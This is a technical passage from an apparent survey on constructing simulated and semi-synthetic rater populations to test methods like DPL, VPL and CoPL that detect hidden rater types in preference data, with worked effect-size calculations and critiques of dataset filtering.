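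To draw the labels, the program computes the probability of choosing *a* for each rater and each assigned pair, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and records *a* if the number is below that probability. It should also randomise which response appears first. It then writes a data file and a key. The data file contains only what the chosen format allows, so it never includes the types. The key contains each rater's type, the utilities, the exact choice probabilities and the random seed. The experimenter can use the key to calculate τ for every pair and to run an oracle test, which receives the planted types and so gives an upper limit on the power of tests that do not receive them.

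The same key can supply a null population, in which all raters behave alike. Every rater chooses *a* on each pair with the original population's average probability, so the pooled choices look the same as before. Setting the length weight to zero for everybody would also leave one type, but it would change how often each response wins, and a detector might react to that change.

### Noise rules for scripted raters

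Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provide a widely applicable set of noise rules. Their benchmark tests algorithms that train simulated robots from a teacher's preferences between two short clips of movement. A scripted teacher adds up the reward in each clip and then applies four rules in order:

1. If neither clip reaches a minimum total, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the totals differ by less than a threshold, the teacher calls the clips equal.
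3. Otherwise, the teacher picks a clip using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward difference multiplied by a rationality constant β. A discount γ can give later moments in the clip more weight.
4. The teacher reverses this choice with probability ε.

At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and at large β it almost always picks the option with higher utility. Only the product of β and the utility difference affects choices, so β is needed to turn a one-unit difference between types into an effect size. Suppose one type values *a* one unit above *b* and an equally common type values it one unit below. Then τ is 0.01 at β = 0.2, 0.21 at β = 1, and almost exactly 1 at β = 20, the value *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* uses.

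Lee and colleagues define six teachers, starting from one without noise and changing a single setting at a time. The last column of the table describes what each teacher would mean for detecting types.

| Teacher | Setting | Consequence for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No errors | All disagreement comes from types |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errors fall mostly on pairs with similar utilities |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Errors are equally common on all pairs |
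| Skip | Minimum total above 0 | Missing answers may reveal the type |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Close pairs produce ties instead of arbitrary choices |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | A bias, which becomes a type if γ varies between raters |

The difference between Stoc and Mistake matters most. Stoc picks the better response 62% of the time when the utilities are 0.5 apart and 98% of the time when they are 4 apart. Mistake picks it 90% of the time in both cases. Two camps that always disagree have τ = 1, but Mistake's 10% error rate reduces τ to 0.64, even on pairs where the camps have strong preferences.

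Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, and both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. This shows that a method tested only on noiseless raters may look much better than it is. The result does not measure how noise affects the detection of types, because both algorithms were learning a single reward function.

Thresholds need a scale too. *RIME* (2024), which uses the same teachers, sets the equality threshold at 10% of the average reward a clip of that length would earn under the robot's current behaviour. The threshold therefore rises as the robot improves. For planted raters of responses, a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the typical utility difference would work similarly.

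Noise may reverse fewer labels than a paper's description suggests. *ABC-Align* adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the utility difference and describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noise can change the label. But with 20 features and the stated weights, the utility difference has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise should reverse only about 2.5% of labels. Experimenters can avoid this confusion by reporting the share of labels that noise reversed, which they can easily count from the key.

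Human errors may follow a different rule from any of these. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared noiseless scripted labels with the majority choice of 50 people per pair. They found that people had more difficulty as the clips came closer to the target behaviour. An error rate that varies by pair fits this result better than a constant one.

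### A planted population on a line

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on a population simple enough to work out by hand. A response is a number *a* between 0 and 1, and the hidden context *z* is a fair coin, 0 or 1. The utility is:

- u(*a*, *z*) = *a*, if *a* is below 0.8
- u(*a*, *z*) = 2*az*, if *a* is 0.8 or more

A response *a* below 0.8 is worth *a* whatever the coin shows. A response of 0.8 or above is worth either 0 or 2*a*, with equal probability, so its expected utility is also *a*. Expected utility is therefore highest for the response at 1. The only other randomness is in ties, which the rater breaks at random. Otherwise, it always picks the response with the higher utility.

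A standard reward model learns a different order, which follows the Borda count. To derive it for a response below 0.8, compare it with a random opponent. The opponent is smaller than *a* with probability *a*, and then *a* wins. The opponent is 0.8 or more with probability 0.2, and then *a* wins if the coin makes the opponent worthless, which happens half the time. The total is:

Borda count of *a* = *a* + 0.5 × 0.2 = *a* + 0.1

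A response from 0.8 up beats every opponent below 0.8 when *z* = 1 and loses to them when *z* = 0, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Against opponents from 0.8 up, both are worthless when *z* = 0, and winning half of these ties contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. When *z* = 1, the response beats those between 0.8 and *a*, which contributes 0.5 × (*a* − 0.8). Together:

Borda count of *a* = 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.5 × (*a* − 0.8) = (*a* + 0.1)/2

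| Response | Utility if *z* = 0 | Utility if *z* = 1 | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The Borda count drops by half at 0.8. The response with the highest expected utility has the same Borda count as the one at 0.45, and a chatbot trained on these scores would give responses just below 0.8.

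The Bradley-Terry model that best fits the preference data predicts an average win rate for each response equal to that response's average win rate in the data. Responses with higher scores also have higher predicted average win rates, so the scores rank the responses by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order. In the experiment, the utilities learned by standard preference learning closely matched the Borda count.

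The proof assumes that the model can give each response any score and that all pairs appear equally often. If a simulation shows some pairs more often than others, the fitted scores may not follow the Borda count, even if the code is correct.

The fitted model can still fail to rank responses by expected utility when most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In another example from the paper, response *a* has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Response *b* has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the others, and *c* has a utility of 2 for everybody. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Only 60% of raters prefer *a* to each of the others, while 90% prefer *b* to *c*. The Borda count is 0.60 for *b* and 0.57 for *a*, so the fitted model ranks *b* first.

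The paper proves, under mild conditions, that the two orders agree if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. A planted population with only this kind of hidden context would therefore never show the problem. The line example does show it, because the coin affects only some of the responses.

The coin can represent two types of rater if each rater keeps the same *z* throughout, or one type whose judgement of some responses is erratic if the coin is tossed again for every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for both, suggesting that high variance above 0.8 could come from irrationality or unobserved variables. Like the switching raters described earlier, the second version is a null population for a detector of rater types, and DPL cannot distinguish it from the first.

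### How DPL estimates a spread

The mean-and-variance version of DPL outputs a mean M(*a*) and a standard deviation S(*a*) for each response and treats the utility as normally distributed. If the rater preferred *a* to *b*, the loss is:

loss = −log Φ( (M(*a*) − M(*b*)) / √(S(*a*)² + S(*b*)²) )

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from the distribution for *a* exceeds one from the distribution for *b*. If the mean for *a* is 1 higher than the mean for *b*, this probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. So training can account for split choices by widening the distributions instead of moving the means together.

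The categorical version uses fixed utility levels *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and outputs a probability *q* for each:

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*(*u*ᵢ | *a*) *q*(*u*ⱼ | *b*) *w*ᵢⱼ

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *u*ᵢ is higher than *u*ⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if *u*ᵢ is lower. This version can place half the probability on a low level and half on a high one, which matches the responses above 0.8. The mean-and-variance version must approximate the two values with a single wide bell curve.

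Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten levels when they applied the categorical version to language models, and added a small bonus for spreading probability over several levels to stabilise training. This bonus might create some spread even in a population without hidden context, which is one reason to run each version separately on null populations.

In the line experiment, DPL produced wide distributions for responses above 0.8, as intended. But the population had only one effect size, a fair coin that affected a fifth of the responses. The paper reports the learned distributions without a rule for declaring a detection, and it includes no line population where the coin has no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

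An experimenter could extend this example by moving the boundary. The coin affects 36% of random pairs with the boundary at 0.8, about 10% at 0.95, and none at 1. The population at 1 would make a poor null, however, because its raters never make mistakes. The experimenter should also test the detector on a population with one type of rater and ordinary noise.

### What r² can and cannot recover

DPL's summary of a whole dataset, r², compares two variances. V is the variance of the mean utility across responses, and W is the variance caused by hidden context within a response, averaged over responses:

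r² = V / (V + W)

For the line population, the mean utility is *a*, which is uniform between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 = 0.083. When *a* is below 0.8, utility has no variance. When *a* is 0.8 or higher, utility is 0 or 2*a* with equal probability, so its variance is *a*². Averaging the variance over all responses gives W = (1 − 0.8³)/3 = 0.163. The planted r² is therefore V / (V + W) = 0.083 / 0.246, or about 0.34.

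Comparisons do not contain enough information for DPL to recover the r² of 0.34. Suppose responses from 0.8 up were worth *az* instead of 2*az*. When *z* = 1, they would still beat everything below 0.8 and keep their order among themselves, and when *z* = 0, they would still be worthless. Every choice would stay the same, but V would be 0.043 and W would be 0.041, so r² would rise to 0.52. The expected utility of the best response would also fall from 1 to 0.5, which would change the ranking by expected utility.

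In a more extreme case, one of two equal types values every response exactly 10 units more than the other does. The types never disagree, yet the planted r² is about 0.003, so planted r² is a poor measure of effect size. The share of pairs on which the types choose differently and the average of τ over pairs are better measures because they depend only on choices. If each rater on the line keeps the same *z*, τ is 1 for pairs with one response on each side of 0.8, 0.25 for pairs with both above it, and 0 for pairs with both below. The average is 0.33 whether the upper responses are worth 2*az* or *az*, and its closeness to 0.34 is a coincidence.

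Ordinary noise in raters' choices can also lower r². A Bradley-Terry rater chooses as if each utility carried a new random error with variance π²/6, or about 1.64, and DPL counts this error as hidden context. For a single type with utility 3.2*a*, V is 0.85 and r² is again 0.34. With utility 10*a*, r² would be 0.84. A low r² may therefore reflect noisy raters rather than raters of different types, so any cut-off has to come from a null population with realistic noise.

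The spread of individual responses is slightly more informative. The noisy single type has about the same spread everywhere, whereas the planted coin produces that spread only above 0.8. But a single type that finds some responses especially hard to judge would also produce an uneven spread.

DPL's loss does not match how raters in the line population compare responses. A planted rater applies the same *z* to both responses, while the loss draws the two utilities independently. When 0.9 is compared with 0.85, the rater prefers 0.9 if *z* = 1 and is indifferent if *z* = 0. Each value of *z* is equally likely, so 0.9 wins with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. With independent draws, there is a 25% chance that 0.9 has utility 0 while 0.85 has utility 1.7, which never happens in the planted population. The probability that 0.9 wins is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625.

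DPL would therefore mispredict these choices even if it had exactly the right distribution for every response, and it can fit the data better only by getting some distributions wrong. For responses on the line, this affects only the 4% of pairs in which both responses are 0.8 or more. It could affect far more pairs in a population where types differ on most responses.

### Identifying the type of a particular rater

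DPL can show that raters disagree about a response, but not which rater holds which view. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, using four types of simulated rater whose bell-shaped preferences peak at different points on a line. A Bradley-Terry model averaged the peaks, and DPL gave a wide spread without separating the types. The paper's own method, variational preference learning (VPL), recovered all four types.

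VPL needs data that records which rater made each comparison. An encoder network takes several labelled comparisons from one rater and outputs a normal distribution over a short list of numbers that represents the rater's tastes. A second network takes a sample from this distribution and a response, and outputs a reward. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the rater's choices, computed with this personalised reward, plus a penalty for moving the encoder's distribution away from a prior shared by all raters. The penalty tends to keep raters' distributions close together unless separating them improves prediction.

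The missing utility scale is a problem here too. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards were hard to compare across raters because their scales differed greatly. One of their remedies replaced a response's reward with the average probability that the rater would prefer it to other responses. This amounts to a separate Borda count for each rater.

The Pets dataset, created to test VPL on text, has two planted types of rater. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and each comparison pairs sentences about two different animals. Both types rank birds first and rabbits last, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite orders, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals. The raters follow their rankings without error. The table shows how accurately models based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted the raters' choices.

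| Method | All pairs | Cat-dog pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 94.9% | 63.3% |
| DPL | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% |

The first column provides little information about hidden types, because a model that ignores them can still get five of the six animal pairs right. On cat-dog pairs, the first two methods can do better than chance by predicting the larger group's preference, and Poddar and colleagues note that their datasets are not balanced. Neither of these methods receives any information about the rater, so the comparison with VPL mainly shows how much rater-linked data help.

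The dataset also makes VPL's task unusually easy. For each prediction, the encoder receives one to four sample choices by the same rater, each between a cat and a dog. The raters make no mistakes, so a single sample reveals the rater's type. VPL still has to learn from the sentences that the difference between cats and dogs matters, but it never has to find an informative comparison among uninformative ones.

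If the samples came equally often from all six animal pairs, a single sample would be a cat-dog choice only 17% of the time, and a set of four would include at least one 52% of the time. If sets of one, two, three and four samples were equally common, the samples would reveal the rater's type in about 35% of cases, and the encoder would have to guess in the rest. Even a perfect method could predict only about 68% of cat-dog choices if the groups were the same size. The score of 100% therefore depends on how the experimenter selected the samples as well as on the method.

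The paper contains evidence of this effect from a simulated tidying task, in which a robot had to infer whether a user sorts kitchen objects by material or by function. The robot's accuracy increased with the number of questions, because both kinds of user answered some questions the same way. In a test on other text, Poddar and colleagues introduced errors by reversing some of the sample choices at random. VPL still beat the earlier methods with 25% of the choices reversed, and longer samples helped. At 50%, the samples carried no information, and VPL did no better than Bradley-Terry.

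An experimenter could make Pets harder by drawing the samples from all animal pairs, adding errors, or making one group rare. Pets also needs a version in which everybody has the same ranking. VPL lost no accuracy when Poddar and colleagues ran it with a single simulated user on a different dataset. It predicted 77.16% of choices, against 77.04% for Bradley-Terry. But a model can predict just as well while its encoder sorts identical raters into spurious groups. Only repeated runs on a population of identical raters, with a fixed rule for what counts as a group, would show how often that happens.

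## Giving known types to raters of real text

Most detectors of hidden context are meant for chatbot data, so they have to find differences between raters in data made up of prompts and responses. Semi-synthetic data test whether they can. The experimenter takes real prompts and responses from an existing dataset and replaces some or all of the preference labels with labels from simulated raters. The text keeps the topics, lengths and flaws of real chatbot output, and the experimenter still knows which type of rater produced each simulated label.

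The labels can come from two different labelling instructions, from scores on separate attributes, or from reward models that other researchers have trained. This choice determines how much the experimenter knows about the types.

### Two criteria in one dataset

HH-RLHF already contains both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, but when Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the original labels, they found that the criterion was not hidden. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part aimed to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt and score the responses accordingly.

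To break this link, they chose a random half of the dataset and had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel it by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's instructions followed those given to the human annotators. For harmlessness, the model picked the more harmful response and the program then reversed the label. As a check, GPT-3.5 also labelled by the same criterion as the humans, and its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The paper describes this as similar to the agreement between the original dataset's researchers and its annotators. It is still low, since random labels would agree 50% of the time. If both labellers were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 76% of the time.

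The r² values given earlier came from these data and were lower for the combined data than for either criterion alone (0.53 against 0.89 and 0.77 in the mean-and-variance version). On ordinary requests, every helpfulness label comes from a human and every harmlessness label from GPT-3.5, while on provocative prompts the reverse is true. So for any given prompt, a change of criterion is also a change of labeller, and both are hidden in the combined data. If the single-criterion models also used the relabelled data, which is not stated explicitly in the paper, then the labeller could be inferred from the prompt in those datasets. Part of the fall in r² could therefore come from differences between humans and GPT-3.5. A fair control would replace a random half of the human labels with GPT-3.5 labels made by the same criterion, keeping the same mixture of labellers but only one criterion.

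Forced choices may also have added noise. Two replies to a recipe request are usually both harmless, so GPT-3.5 had to pick the more harmful one with little basis for the choice. Such labels would lower r² even though they reflect no preference.

There is some evidence that DPL put the extra spread on responses where the criteria conflict. The paper tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied. Compliant answers tend to be both more helpful and more harmful, so the two criteria conflict. The fixed-level version preferred the compliant response in 32.1% of pairs when ranking by average utility, but in only 13.4% when ranking by the lowest 1% of each response's distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. The compliant responses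 must therefore have had wider distributions. But the paper gives no such figures for DPL models trained on a single criterion, so the width might reflect unusual text rather than conflicting criteria.

These results don't give a detection rate. The paper reports one r² per dataset and version, without error bars, and sets no threshold below which r² would count as a detection. Setting a threshold would require training a separate model on each of many single-criterion datasets to measure how much r² varies by chance. These models would also need the same training schedule as the model under test. In the paper, the single-criterion and combined models had about the same number of training steps, but the single-criterion models went through their data twice and the combined model only once.

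In this construction, the experimenter knows the criterion behind each label, and hence the share of each type, but not the effect size. To measure that, the same labeller would have to judge the same pairs by both criteria, so that the experimenter could count how often the choices differ. The types also belong to comparisons, not to people, so for a detector that needs rater-linked data, the experimenter has to invent raters and give each one labels from a single criterion.

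### Raters who follow attribute scores

UltraFeedback is a dataset of 64,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with scores for each response on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues turned these scores into a set of simulated raters called UltraFeedback-P. Each rater considers one attribute and prefers the response with the higher score on it. The two-rater version uses helpfulness and honesty, and the four-rater version uses all four attributes.

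Here the experimenter knows the whole choice rule. A rater could weight several attributes, for example 70% helpfulness and 30% honesty, and moving two raters' weights closer together would shrink the effect size in small steps. UltraFeedback-P uses only the extreme case, where each rater puts all the weight on one attribute and makes no errors. The type names can be misleading, because the "honesty" rater prefers whichever response the dataset scores as more honest, and a person who values honesty might score the same responses differently.

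For the two-rater version, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the raters agreed or at least one had no preference, which left about 4,000 of the 64,000. They wanted a dataset that no model could predict well without distinguishing the raters, which is a reasonable aim for comparing personalised reward models. The filter is less suitable for estimating detection power, because it makes raters who differ only slightly appear to disagree on every pair.

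The two raters make opposite choices on about 6% of pairs in the full dataset and on every pair in the filtered one. With equal shares of the two types, τ is 1 on every remaining pair. Before filtering, τ averaged at most 0.30, even if one rater had a preference and the other tossed a coin on every removed pair.

The filter also makes a small set of labels more informative about a rater's type. A rater who labels 8 random pairs from the full dataset has a 60% chance of seeing none on which the types make opposite choices. In the filtered data, all 8 pairs would be of this kind, and a rater would need to label about 128 pairs from the full dataset to see as many. A power estimate from the filtered data would therefore be far too high for a study that collects ordinary comparisons.

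Filtering increases the possible gain from personalisation in the same way. If the removed pairs counted as agreement, the best possible model that ignored the rater would get about 97% of choices right on the full dataset, because it would miss only half of the 6%, and knowing the rater could add 3 percentage points. On the filtered pairs, a model that ignores the rater cannot beat 50%, so knowing the rater could add 50 points. The table shows the accuracies that Poddar and colleagues measured with GPT-2.

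| Method | Two raters | Four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| DPL | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The filter makes the types impossible to find for detectors that work on anonymous data, even though it makes them very easy to find for the other family of detectors. If two raters disagree on every pair and each supplies half the choices, they form a matched population of the kind described earlier, and their pooled choices look like coin tosses.

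The four-rater version has a less obvious problem, which is that the pairs missing from a rater's data depend on the rater's type. Poddar and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all four raters agreed, and then removed from each rater's data the pairs that this rater scored as equal. This left each rater with about 7,500 pairs, but not the same ones. A detector could separate the honesty rater from the helpfulness rater by comparing their lists of pairs, without looking at their choices. Recording ties, or breaking them at random, would avoid this.

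VPL infers a rater's type from a sample of their choices, which allows another shortcut. In these experiments, the sampled pairs came from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for the larger Llama-2-7B. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a known set of survey questions, with each new user answering two to eight of them. With so few pairs, VPL's encoder could memorise how each type answers them instead of learning what distinguishes helpful text from honest text. A detector with this advantage may do much worse when each rater has judged different pairs.

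### Many raters with few labels each

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapts UltraFeedback-P to a more realistic situation, in which many people each give a few labels. Its 10,000 simulated raters are divided evenly between two or four types, and its survey set contains 25,993 pairs. Each rater labels 8 randomly chosen pairs when there are two types and 16 when there are four. In a second version of both designs, the number varies between raters, from 1 to 15 with two types and from 1 to 31 with four, but the averages stay the same.

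With 8 labels per rater, each pair of responses receives about three labels, and a given rater shares a pair with only about 25 of the other 9,999 raters, so a detector can rarely compare two raters directly. CoPL, the method in the paper, links raters indirectly, using a graph that connects them to the responses they preferred or rejected. The graph can link two raters who never judged the same pair through other raters who share pairs with both.

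The effect size in these designs differs from that in the original two-rater dataset, although the names are almost the same. Choi and colleagues took their pairs from the four-rater version, so their data again include some pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty raters agree. A model that ignores the rater scored 74.5% on test pairs where the two types agree, 49.9% where they disagree, and 61.8% overall, which implies that the types disagree on about 52% of the pairs.

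| Data with helpfulness and honesty raters | Pairs with opposite choices | Chance that 8 labels include none of these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of UltraFeedback | about 6% | 60% |
| CoPL, two types | about 52% | 0.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two raters | 100% | 0% |

The effect size varies by a factor of 16 across the three rows, even though all three use the same two choice rules and much of the same text. A paper that names only the dataset and the types therefore doesn't give readers enough information to tell how large the effect is.

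Choi and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each true type, which shows how much a method could gain from knowing the types. These are the accuracies with Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, in the designs with a fixed number of labels:

| Method | Two types, 8 labels each | Four types, 16 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| VPL | 61.1% | 56.0% |
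| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Separate model for each true type | 64.5% | 61.5% |

With two types, giving the model every rater's type adds less than 3 points. The raters follow their attribute scores without error, so most of the gap between 64.5% and 100% must come from the difficulty of judging helpfulness or honesty from the text. Choi and colleagues suggest that their small model missed subtle differences in style between responses. With four types, CoPL did slightly better than the models given the true types, so those models' scores are not a true upper limit.

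Using only the graph of who preferred which response, with no text, worked much better. It predicted 84.8% of unseen choices with two types and 90.0% with four. So 8 or 16 labels per rater contain plenty of information about types if the same responses are also shown to other raters. When a detector fails on semi-synthetic data, the cause may be how it processes the text rather than how it handles raters. An experimenter can check by rerunning it with the attribute scores in place of the text. If power rises sharply, a better language model might help more than additional raters.

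### Features computed from the text

Attributes can also be computed from the text instead of taken from somebody's scores. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) computes 13 features of each UltraFeedback response, such as length, share of adverbs, alliterations, and the number of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater either likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible raters, and always chooses the response with the higher total.

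A single setting, *p*, controls how much these raters differ. It is the probability that a rater likes any given feature. At *p* = 0.5, two random raters differ on 6.5 of the 13 features on average and would disagree on about half of all pairs. At *p* = 0.9, they differ on 2.3 features and would disagree on about a quarter of pairs, assuming the features are independent and vary equally. At *p* = 1, every rater likes every feature, so the same program produces a null population on the same text. Intermediate settings produce many overlapping types rather than a few distinct ones, so a method that looks for two or three clusters may find nothing even though the raters differ.

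The drawback of these types is that few people choose a chatbot's answer based on its adverbs. Barreto and colleagues gave two leading language models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten choices by one of these raters and asked them to predict another of that rater's choices. Neither model did better than chance. Barreto and colleagues' own method, which learns features shared by all raters, reached about 70% accuracy. The experimenter can describe and compute these types exactly, but a detector that relies on a language model's predictions of what people like may miss them and still work on human tastes.

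### Reward models as raters

In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used trained reward models in place of raters. They had eight public reward models score the UltraFeedback responses. They also used PersonalLLM, a dataset by Zollo and colleagues in which ten reward models have scored each example. Each model acts as one rater, and the response it scores higher counts as its preferred one.

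A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so anyone with the model can reproduce its choices. It can also score new responses, whereas a rater built from UltraFeedback's scores can only compare responses already scored in that dataset. Because reward models are trained on human comparisons, their choices may be closer to real people's than those of a rater that favors alliteration.

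A reward model used as a simulated rater has no plain description of what it rewards, so the experimenter can know every choice it will make and still not know what type of rater it is. The number of types is also unclear, because eight models trained on similar data might amount to eight types or to two. If a detector sorts them into three groups, the experimenter has no correct answer to check that against.

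The models also often agree with each other. Barreto and colleagues attribute this to their training, which makes each model reflect an average over many people. To get more disagreement, they dropped every example in which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. With eight raters, this leaves only 5–3 and 4–4 splits. Two models drawn at random disagree on 54% of examples with a 5–3 split and 57% of those with a 4–4 split, more often than two raters tossing coins would. The filter produces these rates for any eight raters, however similar they are.

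Such a filter makes even a null population look divided. Suppose eight identical raters each pick the better response with probability 0.8. Any two of them disagree on 32% of all pairs. The filter keeps about 20% of the pairs, and on those, two raters disagree at least 54% of the time. Anyone who filters a planted population by disagreement should therefore apply the same filter to the null population, or choose the pairs with one set of labels and give the detector a fresh set.

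After filtering, Barreto and colleagues trained their method on all but one of the reward models, then adapted it to the last one using 50 of that model's choices. In most cases, it matched or clearly beat the methods they compared it with. So the differences between reward models are regular enough to learn from a few dozen labels, at least on pairs where the models disagree.

These differences may still have little to do with taste. Suppose two reward models approximate the same ranking of responses, but one gets 95% of pairs right and the other 75%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 27.5% of pairs, close to the 30% for the two types in the previous section that preferred long and short responses. Because each model repeats its errors, the disagreement counts as persistent, and repeat labels will not reveal that it comes from errors. Pairs with a checkable answer, such as sums,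 can show whether one model is less accurate, but they can't show that accuracy explains the whole disagreement, since a less accurate model may also have unusual tastes.

The natural way to add noise is to feed score differences into the Bradley-Terry formula, but reward models use different scales. If typical differences are 0.5 for one model and 5 for another, the first will pick its higher-scoring response 62% of the time and the second 99%. The experimenter would have accidentally created a careless type. Dividing each model's score differences by their typical size prevents this.

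### Which construction to use

The choice depends on what a detector is supposed to find, and on which null population the experimenter can build to go with it.

| Source of labels | Known about the types | Not known | Matching null population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria | Criterion behind each label | How often the criteria conflict | One criterion, with the same mix of labellers |
| Attribute scores or computed features | Complete choice rule | Whether people have such tastes | One set of weights for all raters, with noise |
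| Reward models | Every choice, including on new text | What each model values, and how many types there are | One reward model for all raters, with noise |

The two-criteria construction suits a developer who has pooled data from several labelling projects and worries that their instructions differed. It is the only one of the three that can keep human choices, although relabelling replaces half of them.

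Attribute scores or computed features are better for a study of power because the experimenter can vary the distance between types, their shares and the noise one at a time, and can calculate the effect size in advance. The main results should come from unfiltered pairs. If a filter is unavoidable, the report should give the share of pairs removed and the share on which the types disagree before and after filtering.

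Reward models are most useful for checking a detector that already works on planted attributes. The detector's designers may have unintentionally tuned it to differences that are easy to name, such as length or honesty. If it fails to separate two reward models that disagree on 30% of unfiltered pairs, its power to detect attribute types of the same effect size does not carry over to other differences. If it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret until the experimenter has ruled out that one model is just worse than the other.

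## Using language models prompted as personas

A persona rater is a language model prompted to choose between two responses as a described person would. An experimenter might describe a retired teacher who dislikes long answers, show the model a question with two responses, and record its choice. Such a rater can judge any text, and its type has a plain description, whereas the type of a reward model used as a rater does not. But the experimenter writes only the description, and the choice probabilities depend on how the language model responds to it. The experimenter therefore has to measure those probabilities before knowing which types the population contains.

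### How PERSONA builds and labels its data

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 such personas. They took basic facts such as age, income and occupation from US census microdata, which are survey records of individual people. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen the profiles for contradictions, which removed about 8.5% of them. A program added scores on five personality traits, along with values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended attributes such as lifestyle, for a total of 33 attributes. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines, a Democrat who gardens and gestures while speaking. Another is a ten-year-old girl, so a study meant to represent adult annotators would have to remove some profiles.

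Castricato and colleagues took the questions from PRISM, keeping the 3,868 of 8,011 that GPT-4 classed as controversial. They gave each persona 200 of these at random, which produced 317,200 pairs of responses. The selection didn't depend on the personas' profiles, so a detector cannot guess a rater's type from the topics of the questions.

To produce each pair of responses, GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the persona's profile. It then received the profile, criticised its answer from the persona's point of view, and rewrote it to suit the persona without mentioning the persona's attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred response without a rater choosing between the two. As a check, Castricato and colleagues had an evaluator play the persona and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

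The personas may contribute little to that figure. The prompt for the criticism describes every persona as preferring short answers and hating long ones, regardless of its profile, and the prompt for the rewrite requires fewer tokens than the original. The rewrite may also be better because it is a second draft. An evaluator without a persona might therefore pick the rewrite nearly as often. If it did so 90% of the time, the profile would raise the rate by only 6 percentage points.

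### Tailored pairs and the need for cross-labelling

The published labels are unsuitable for testing whether a detector can find types. About 79 personas receive each of the 3,000 training questions, but each compares the original answer with a different rewrite. Only one persona therefore labels each pair, so no two raters can disagree about it. The labels would also look the same if all 1,586 personas shared a preference for short rewrites.

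A method for rater-linked data could still separate the personas from the text of the responses. If GPT-4 uses more religious language in rewrites for religious personas, the method can sort raters by the text written for them. UltraFeedback-P had a similar shortcut, in which the list of pairs in a rater's data revealed the rater's type.

To use these personas, experimenters need new labels, with many personas judging the same pairs. They could, for example, take the rewrites that two personas received for the same question and ask every persona to choose between them. GPT-4 wrote both under the same instruction to be brief, so length should matter less. With 100 personas and 200 pairs, this takes 20,000 judgements, or 40,000 if each persona sees every pair in both orders.

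Hidden context is easier to detect in pairs built this way because GPT-4 tailored each response to a particular person. It was also easier to detect in the filtered pairs in UltraFeedback-P. Estimates of a detector's power on ordinary preference data should use ordinary chatbot responses, which usually differ less in the values they express.

### What human checks of personas show

Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. The researchers asked each participant to read one profile, set aside their own preferences, and answer ten questions by choosing the response that the persona would prefer. They then compared the participants' majority choice for each persona with the choices of models playing the same persona.

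They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both sides choose each option half the time, a kappa of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of questions, and 0.8 means 90%. Most of GPT-4's values fell between 0.6 and 0.8. Each persona's kappa is only a rough estimate because it is based on ten questions. If true agreement were 85%, the standard error of kappa would be about 0.23.

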